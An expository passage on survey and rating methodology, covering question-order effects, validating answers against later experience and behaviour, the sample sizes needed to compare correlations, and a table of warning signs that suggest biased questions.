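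To decide between versions, researchers need evidence that fits what they want to measure and that neither version could have influenced. If they want to predict how people will feel, they can use experience reports, such as answers to random prompts over a week. They should collect these on other days and without naming the feature. Deaton found that political questions affected people's reports of their feelings later in the same interview, so those reports couldn't be an independent check. The National Academies' *Additional Conceptual and Measurement Issues* discusses how context and question order can bias measures of experienced well-being.

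Later behaviour can help when the question is about what people want. Suppose tenants say a large kitchen matters more than a short commute. Whether they renew the lease after a year is better evidence than whether they signed it, because they may have signed just after comparing two kitchens. But people also renew because moving is expensive, so a researcher would need to compare many tenants with different kitchens and commutes.

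Researchers can also ask people to judge something after they have lived with it or acted on it. For example, a rater may prefer a warm answer to a tax question over a more accurate one, but someone who followed the warm answer may change their mind after the tax office contacts them about a mistake. Some mistakes are never discovered, so later judgements can miss them too. The follow-up survey should also ask for an overall judgement before mentioning warmth or accuracy.

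Choosing between two versions on this basis can require as many people as finding the difference did. If answers to one version correlate at 0.30 with later experience and answers to the other at 0.20, q is about 0.11, and the researcher needs roughly 1,380 people per group to detect it. Researchers also can't tell from correlations whether answers are too high or too low overall. To check that, they need an outside measure in the same units as the original question.

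The table lists results that should make a researcher suspect the questions, with a likely cause and a next check for each.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The average changes when a topic comes first | Most people feel the same way about the topic, or the groups differ | Compare the groups' backgrounds, then repeat the test with a transition question in both versions |
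| The average stays the same but the correlation rises | The topic gets more weight, or the answers are less spread out | Compare standard deviations and regression weights |
| The correlation falls when the questions appear together | People leave the topic out of their overall answer | State in the question whether to include it |
| Ratings from one session agree far better than ratings weeks apart | Mood or habits in using the scale affect both | Measure the feature on another day for everyone |
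| Only one subgroup shows an effect | The topic matters more to that group, or the researcher ran many tests | Name the subgroup in advance and test a new sample |
| A small study finds a large effect | Chance has exaggerated a smaller effect | Repeat it with enough people to detect a q of 0.10 |
| A feature matters only when people see options side by side | The comparison makes differences stand out | Ask people who have lived with one of the options |
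| Raters' choices change when the form asks about one quality first | The quality gets more weight, or raters think it is what the developer wants | Ask for the overall choice first, then compare both versions with the judgements of users who acted on the answers |
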